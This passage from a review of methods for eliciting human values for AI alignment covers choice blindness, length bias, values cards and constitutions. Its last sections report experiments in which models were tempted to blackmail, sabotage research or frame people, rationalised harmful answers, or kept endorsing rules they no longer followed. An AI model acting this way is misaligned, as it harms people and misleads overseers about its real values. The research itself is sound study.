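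Liscio and colleagues recognise that when a person's choice conflicts with their motivation, the software may have mislabelled the text, or the person may have made a mistake. They suggest that a system should first check its labels with the people whose two rankings differ most. In a simulation, this improved the rankings no faster than checking with people chosen at random. Still, asking someone what they meant seems better than always letting one source override the other.

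### Explaining a choice one didn't make

People can also give sincere but false explanations of their choices. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts that people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. They explained their choices by citing differences in the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgments and report whatever cause seems plausible. Such reports are accurate when the plausible cause is the real one.

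Identical stockings are an extreme case, because there was no difference in quality to report. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested choices between things that did differ. They showed people two photographs of faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one, then to explain their choice while looking at the photograph. On some trials, the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs, so people were looking at the face they had turned down. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and otherwise often gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

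In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg ran a similar experiment on moral opinions, using a questionnaire that reversed some of people's answers after they had given them. People detected between a third and a half of the reversals, so they noticed more when they probably already had views on the subject.

Wu applied the method to chatbot feedback. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of replies. For four of the pairs, the page that asked them to justify their choice showed the reply they had rejected as the one they had selected. They reported 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 people reported none. One person, for example, had chosen a reply that connected Lucifer's title of "morning star" with Venus. The page then showed a reply that called Lucifer a planet, and the person praised it as specific and accurate.

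That example is less typical than the detection rate suggests. The justifications for the 200 swaps fell into four groups:

| What the person wrote | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Described the reply they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped reply | 42 | 21% |
| Gave only general praise | 71 | 35.5% |

In the largest group, people wrote things like "Good response. I like it", which would fit almost any reply. We learn nothing from such reasons beyond the choice itself, because people would write them whatever had decided it. In another 69 cases, people described the reply they had chosen even though it was no longer on the screen, so they evidently remembered something about it, but what they remembered may not have decided the choice. Only the 42 justifications based on the swapped reply can't have been the original reasons.

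The setting also made swaps easy to miss. The justification page showed only one reply, with no label showing whether it had been on the left or right, while professional annotation tools often keep both replies visible. Some people may have noticed a swap but not objected, and 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, some of them only in a later questionnaire. Many of the choices were probably close calls, since people agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. The 9% is therefore a poor guide to how often annotators would miss a swap in practice, but it shows that a fluent justification is weak evidence of a considered preference.

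Replacing people with language models doesn't reliably solve the problem. Wu had 15 models choose a reply and explain why, then told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models corrected the false statement nearly every time, but the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When the models gave their choice without explaining it, four became significantly more likely to accept the false statement. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

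False explanations can also affect what people want later. Wu cites experiments in which researchers swapped people's choices between faces, and the swap influenced their later choices. In others, reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. A developer who asks someone to justify a choice should therefore make sure the person actually made it.

### The influence nobody asked about

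A person can describe the right reply without mentioning what made it appealing. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked for these unstated influences in PRISM, the dataset that supplied the general principles for the grounded constitution. Before using any chatbots, participants rated how important qualities such as factuality, safety and helpfulness were to them. They then had several conversations, each beginning with up to four models answering the same prompt, and rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers.

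Length had the strongest association with the ratings, although the survey didn't ask about it. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer was rated 5.56 points higher on average, after adjusting for the model and other measured features. Relevance to the prompt had the next strongest association, at 3.69 points. These are correlations, so something else about long answers may explain part of the difference. When people later compared two answers from the same model, the association with length was still positive but fell to 1.84 points.

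People's stated priorities had almost no relation to the weight they gave to simple text measures of the same qualities. This is weak evidence that people don't know what they want, because most of these measures were poor. The one for factuality, for instance, counted numbers and capitalised words, and was barely related to how factual people thought an answer was. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured each quality by how highly other participants had rated each model on it. People who said that a quality was relatively important to them gave higher ratings to models that others found strong on it. An increase of one standard deviation in stated importance raised the weight on the quality by 0.93 points on average, compared with 0.08 with the text measures. Matching each priority with the wrong quality removed the effect.

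The improvement may come partly from averaging over many raters, which makes any measure more reliable. It still supports the idea that people evaluate answers with concepts such as factuality, and that counting words is a bad way to learn how people apply those concepts.

The reasons people gave for particular choices are consistent with this account. After each conversation, they rated how well their preferred answer had done on each quality and how much that quality had mattered to their choice. The two ratings were closely related, with a standardised association of 0.55, while the associations between their reasons and the measured features, including length, were below 0.05. Someone who says "I chose it because it was informative" may be correctly reporting how the answer seemed, without knowing that its length made it seem informative.

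Longer answers often contain more information, so length can be a reasonable cue to how informative an answer is. But if the extra text is padding, the person has been misled. PRISM has no independent check of the answers' accuracy, so it can't show how often each happened.

People were more informative about length when they brought it up themselves. Some asked for shorter or longer answers in their written feedback, and those who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave length less weight in their others. The estimates imply that someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would give length roughly no weight. Requests in earlier conversations also predicted the weight in later ones. Chen and colleagues used simple text rules that missed about four out of five requests, so better detection might yield more information from the same comments.

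None of this improved predictions much. A model that ignored individual differences ordered pairs of new answers correctly 65.8% of the time. Adding the reasons a person had given in other conversations brought no detectable improvement, and adding their written feedback raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. A better model with no personal information raised it by 1.11 points. This test doesn't settle whether reasons can help predict choices, because the reasons were ratings of fixed qualities rather than free text, and people had a median of six conversations, which is too few to estimate personal weights well.

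### Reasons as justifications

Much of this is consistent with *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), in which the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people mostly produce reasons to justify themselves and convince others, often after they have already chosen by intuition. A reason can serve these purposes without having caused the choice. Giving a reason also commits the speaker, because other people can then expect them to stick to it.

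This is a good reply when a developer wants to know which principles an AI system should follow. Suppose an annotator prefers a response because it is longer, but sincerely explains her choice by writing that chatbots shouldn't be dismissive. She is wrong about why she chose it, but she has still proposed a sensible rule, and other people can discuss that rule without knowing her real reason. Bell and colleagues treat their constitutions this way, as candidates that the people affected should discuss and ratify before anyone uses them.

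The reply doesn't help a developer predict her next choice. If length decided this one, it will probably influence the next one too, whatever she wrote. The reply also doesn't help anyone estimate how much she cares about each value, which is what Liscio and colleagues wanted to do. A model of how people decide, such as Evaluate, Commensurate, Decide, needs the reasons that influenced them, including ones they would be embarrassed to give.

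Even as a justification, a reason is worth little if the person would have defended the opposite choice just as readily. The participant who praised the reply about the planet Lucifer was probably defending whatever was on the screen. If an annotator says she wants a considerate tone but has always picked long replies, a developer can check whether she is only defending her choices by asking her to choose between a kind, short reply and a curt, long one.

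She should see the pair twice, first without a reminder of what she wrote and then with one. If she picks the considerate reply both times, her reason probably influences her choices. If she switches to it only after the reminder, she seems to endorse the reason but doesn't apply it unprompted. A model of her ratings should then predict that she will reward long replies, while a chatbot that serves her should probably be considerate even in brief replies. If she picks the curt reply even after the reminder, the developer should ask what else mattered before turning her reason into a principle.

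## Representing values as criteria people attend to

When an annotator says she wants a considerate tone, a developer knows which concept she is using but has to guess what she looks for when judging whether a reply is considerate. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, suggest asking her. They define a value by what a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice, and they tested a method for collecting such values on 500 Americans.

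Suppose a man is choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend. He looks for one that is open and quiet enough for a proper conversation. He attends to both criteria, but only the quiet belongs to one of his values, because he cares about being close to his friend. The restaurant has to be open only so that the dinner can happen. Klingefjord and colleagues call criteria like the quiet constitutive, since the person considers attending to them part of living well. They define a value as a set of constitutive criteria that people often use together in a particular kind of choice.

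The idea comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who in 1977 described values as a language for evaluating options, in which one option might seem noble and another mundane. Taylor also thought people can learn by moving from one value to another, if the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. Klingefjord and colleagues combine this with Ruth Chang's suggestion that when two values conflict, a more comprehensive value may show when each should have priority. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might decide when to be blunt by considering what respect for the other person requires.

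Defining values by criteria distinguishes between different values that people call by the same word. Klingefjord and colleagues present three values that could all be called honesty. A person with one of them, "Honest Exchange", looks for precise phrasings and for details that give a full picture. A person with another, "Embodied Authenticity", looks for moments when their words fit or clash with an inner sense of truth. The woman selling a car that burns oil would probably mention the oil if she had the first value. If she had the second, she might instead say that the car has never failed to start, and feel fine about it.

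### From a slogan to criteria

In the trial, each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot and said what the chatbot should consider in its answer. One came from a parent whose ten-year-old son wouldn't do his homework, and another was about what weapons the 6 January rioters used. In the third, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what she should do.

People often start with a slogan or a rule. GPT-4 therefore interviewed them, and had several ways of getting from the slogan to something more specific. It could ask what good thing the rule protects, or what the person pays attention to when living by it. If that didn't work, it could ask for a story from the person's own life, or about someone they admire. It then checked that the criteria weren't merely instrumental and wrote them on a "values card" with a title and a short summary, which the person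 could edit. The abortion question produced criteria like these:

| Starting point | As a one-word value | As criteria for the chatbot's reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Pro-choice" | Freedom, agency | Does it encourage her to make her own choice, without any other agenda? Does it suggest actions that affirm her autonomy? |
| Follow the religious leader | Authority, tradition | Does it help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience? Does it help her see her life through the eyes of someone older? |

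The slogans contradict each other, but a single reply could meet all four criteria. In the interview, 97% of participants produced a card, including some who began with statements like "Abortion is murder". The team then merged cards that expressed the same value, leaving 85 cards.

### Which value is wiser

A set of values cards doesn't show which value a chatbot should follow when two apply. The team asked which values are wiser instead of having people vote, because some people may have learned something others haven't. In this method, value B is wiser than value A in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by B no longer needs A there, for instance because B makes clear what mattered about A.

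That question is hard to answer in the abstract, so GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the team drew an arrow from the old value to the new one and labelled it with the context, such as advising someone in distress. Participants agreed, for example, that helping users put their own understanding into words is wiser than giving them a list of different viewpoints. The team calls the cards and arrows together a moral graph.

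The team used PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages, to find the winning value in each context. A value scores highly if arrows point to it from other high-scoring values. In an invented example, people judge A wiser than each of three other values, and D wiser than A. Three arrows point to A and only one points to D, so A would win a simple count. PageRank passes most of A's score on to D, and with the usual settings D wins by 0.38 to 0.34.

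This lets a rare but better value rank first, as the team intended. It also means D wins because of a single arrow, which depends on how people reacted to one story. GPT-4 wrote that story under instructions to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that they don't know by how much. Writing each story in both directions, from A to D and from D to A, would test this. If people endorse both, they are responding to the storytelling.

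### The trial with 500 Americans

OpenAI funded the trial, according to *OpenAI x DFT*, an early report by the Meaning Alignment Institute, which developed the method. The 500 participants resembled the US population in age, sex and political affiliation, and finished in a median of 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1% felt the process had represented them well, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. People who began with more ideological statements felt as well represented by their cards as everyone else.

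Klingefjord and colleagues also report that 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair. Participants saw only their own value and two neighbours, one that others had judged wiser and one less wise, and 89% agreed that their value's position was fair. That is encouraging, especially since others had judged another value wiser than theirs, but few participants can have had an opinion about the other 82 values.

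The graph contained only one small cycle, a path of arrows that leads back to where it started. The team takes this as a sign of coherence, but the evidence is weak because a graph with only 100 arrows among 85 values has few opportunities for cycles.

The team also tested whether the cards apply beyond the question that produced them. Participants saw a mixture of cards and picked those that would be wise to use for their own question. They picked 38.2% of the cards written for that question and 38.3% of the cards written for the other two. This suggests that the cards generalise, but the team had selected them for their similarity to the participant's own value, which would favour such a result. The result is also hard to reconcile with the claim that values depend heavily on context. A card about homework may simply be vague if it suits a question about abortion just as well.

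The evidence that expertise rises to the top comes from one value on one question. The team identified 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of them. As more judgments came in, it rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes. This is limited evidence, and most of the people with relevant experience put forward other values.

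The team did not train a chatbot on the graph in this trial. They suggest having annotators or a language model rate replies by how well they follow the winning card, but leave open whether people would prefer the result.

### Objections to preferences and to plain text

Edelman and colleagues treat the moral graph as an early example of their "thick models of value". They argue for such models by criticising the two main alternatives. Zhi-Xuan and all three creators of the moral graph helped write the paper.

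Their main objection is that preferences mix values with everything else that affects a choice. Someone who puts a career before relationships makes the same choices whether the motive is ambition or social pressure. Economists have tried to fix this by "laundering" preferences, for example by discounting choices that people make because of addiction or missing information. But someone then has to decide what counts as addiction or full information, and a preference ranking doesn't help with that. Preferences also leave out how values support one another, as when a father looks after his health so that he can be there for his children.

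Developers often avoid these problems by writing values down in ordinary language and relying on a language model to interpret them. Edelman and colleagues call this "values-as-text". In one of their examples, a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam, and the chatbot's instructions are to be helpful. It could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts and stop there. All three fit the instructions, and the chatbot might choose differently next time. If it chooses badly, a developer can't easily tell which word it misinterpreted. If the developer adds "but be safe" to the instructions, the chatbot might refuse to give any medical advice.

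Text can also express things that aren't values. A group that collects statements from the public may get slogans. Statements can also come from the chatbot rather than the user, and after a long conversation it is hard to separate what the user wanted from what the chatbot suggested and the user accepted.

Edelman and colleagues think a model should therefore restrict what counts as a value or norm. They describe four ways to do so:

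1. **Topic or format.** A model can accept only criteria that are part of living well, as the values cards do, or define well-being by what people are able to do and be.
2. **Practice.** A rule counts as a norm only if a community actually follows or accepts it, and a value only if it came from dealing with real moral situations.
3. **Fitness.** A value has to stay useful from many points of view. Honesty does, for example, while most passing preferences don't. Norms might have to be ones that people could justify to each other.
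4. **Improvement.** A new value has to improve on an older one, for instance by correcting an omission.

The moral graph uses the first restriction in its cards and the fourth in its arrows. Edelman and colleagues compare such restrictions to a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence but not what people say with it. They concede in a table that thick models are "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

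### What the format leaves out

The abortion cards suggest that this grammar limits what people can say. All four criteria in the example concern how to help the girl think. A man who believes that abortion is murder thinks she mustn't have one, whatever her mentors advise. For him, the prohibition settles the question and isn't one more thing to pay attention to. A card about consulting wise elders leaves out that prohibition, so some of the agreement between the two sides may come from the format.

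One can reply that a chatbot has to say something to the girl, and that someone who condemns abortion could still want it to send her to a trusted mentor. Participants' satisfaction with their cards supports this reply, but it applies only to advice. If the girl asks the chatbot to book an appointment at a clinic, it has to book one or refuse, and the man's card doesn't show that he objects. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that some conflicts have no balancing value, and suggest voting or separate personalised models for those.

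The rule against merely instrumental criteria raises a similar problem. Edelman and colleagues give "acquiring wealth" as an example of what an interview should exclude. Most people want money for other things, but a woman who grew up with debt collectors at the door might see having savings as part of living with dignity. She and GPT-4 would have to work out in the interview whether her criterion is merely instrumental. She can edit the card, but GPT-4 asks the questions and writes the first draft. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that the distinction is vague and don't try to defend it.

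The exclusion makes some sense if the aim is to decide what an AI system should promote. But a model of how people decide, such as Evaluate, Commensurate, Decide, must include everything that is motivationally salient to a person. Where the man eats dinner depends on opening hours as much as on quiet, and a woman who skips the tomatoes at a salad bar may have no constitutive criterion for doing so.

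The interview may also create some of the distinctions it records. Mercier and Sperber argue that people mostly find their reasons after they have chosen. If so, people may separate their values very little unless something prompts them to, as *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) concludes from similar research. Many participants in the trial said they came out with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. They may have discovered values they already held or worked them out on the spot with GPT-4's help, and the survey doesn't show which. Edelman and colleagues' own objection to text applies here, since the participants may have accepted what the model suggested.

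Researchers could test this by interviewing the same people twice, with two different models, and checking whether the criteria match. They could also offer each person a polished card from someone else's interview. If people endorse it as readily as their own, endorsing a card doesn't show that it describes them.

Finally, values cards are also text, so a language model still has to interpret a line like "opportunities to speak from the heart". A card would settle the exam case if it included an instruction to look for what the student will be able to do alone, but that instruction would help just as much in an ordinary list of instructions.

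### A constitution that explains itself

Much of the criticism of plain text concerns very short text. Klingefjord (2024), in a talk also called *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, criticized a line in an earlier constitution for Anthropic's chatbot Claude that asked for the response that most encourages "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", without indicating how or when these apply. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a related criticism of constitutions that require a model to be both helpful and harmless. It argues that they state a conflict of values without resolving it, and that training then settles the trade-off inside the network, where even the designers can't see it.

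The best reply is that text can also contain reasons. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) keeps a few absolute prohibitions but mostly describes considerations for Claude to weigh. It explains them because Anthropic wants Claude "to understand and ideally agree with the reasoning", and to understand it well enough to construct the rules itself. Such a constitution could state that helpfulness matters because of what people are trying to achieve, and that students usually want to learn the subject. That answers the exam question about as well as a values card. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a constitution that favours judgment over rules should also, in principle, work better in new circumstances.

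When values are written as text, a model can also leave a record of how it applied them. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to check a draft against each principle and explain its revisions. Each training prompt comes with a randomly chosen constitution, so the model has to learn how to reason about principles in general. The explanations would help a developer find which word the model misread, provided they reflect what the model actually did.

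Prose still has no arrows between values, so the reader has to work out which consideration matters more in a new case. Researchers can train language models to test whether they can do this reliably.

### Training on explanations

Anthropic has published the most striking result in favour of explanations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They then trained copies of it on different data:

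| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals of similar temptations | about 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that also discuss ethics and values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Every refusal in the second and third rows showed the right action, so the difference comes from how the responses were written. In the advice data, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution mattered far more than the other steps in producing that data. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

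Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The refusals support this fairly well, but the rewriting step may have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it. The experiments also compare explained with unexplained behaviour, but don't include a model trained on the same rules without reasons.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) made that comparison. The researchers trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, on three constitutions with the same five rules, including to be honest and to avoid harm. One gave no reasons for the rules, one gave the reason that the model's constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from loyalty to America. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems.

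The reasons made little difference, as the three constitutions gave overlapping results throughout. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, compared with 60% for the models trained on constitutions, but this gap had mostly closed after 120 steps. An argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon", appeared in 92% of the constitution-trained models' harmful answers and 34% of the original model's. Such arguments were about as common in the model trained with reasons as in the other two. The three models also scored similarly on tests of honesty and misalignment, just as Bell and colleagues' two constitutions had produced similar benchmark scores.

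This is good evidence that not just any reason will protect a rule, but the reason tested was peculiar. The constitution told the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. That doesn't help a model recognise harm, and helping one person make a shiv hardly threatens America's lead. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each constitution. They cite an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues with the opposite result, in which explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules. That experiment didn't go on to reward the models for breaking the rules.

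Another experiment recreates the problem with the flurk replies, where one choice fits two reasons. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, had models choose ships for trading runs. A model could follow a charter of rules or maximise profit, and in the training examples both led to the same choice. Before seeing these examples, some models had read 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. The documents led one of these models to follow the charter 90% of the time in new cases where the two motives conflicted.

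The effect was fragile. When the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before, so a developer who only asked about its values wouldn't have noticed the change. Reading about rules also had a weak effect on behaviour that the examples never showed. For two rules of this kind, it raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The documents described a charter and included demonstrations of it, so the results are better evidence about written principles in general than about reasons. They are still evidence against the idea that a good explanation can make up for bad examples.

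Reward models allow a closer comparison with bare preferences, because some write out their reasoning before they pick a reply. *R-Align* (2026) trained one such model only on whether it picked the reply people preferred. Its accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of answers that were right for sound reasons fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. Also judging the reasoning during training raised that share to 54.0%. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) similarly found that training on outcomes alone made models' reasons less like people's. Adding reasons to the training increased the similarity by 12.1% on familiar data but only 1.4% on a different dataset.

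Research on other language tasks also gives reason for caution. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) tested several ways of training on explanations and found that only one consistently beat training on the answers alone. That method scored the answer and the explanation separately, so that learning to explain didn't interfere with learning to answer. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) found that explanations helped a good deal on some difficult tasks, but helped less or distracted models on simpler ones.

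None of these experiments used values cards. To test the format fairly, developers could rewrite a set of cards as a prose constitution, keeping the same criteria, contexts and reasons for ranking one value above another. They could then train one copy of a model on the cards and another on the prose, and ask both for the answers to a take-home exam. If the copies behave alike, the content of the interviews is useful and the card format isn't needed.
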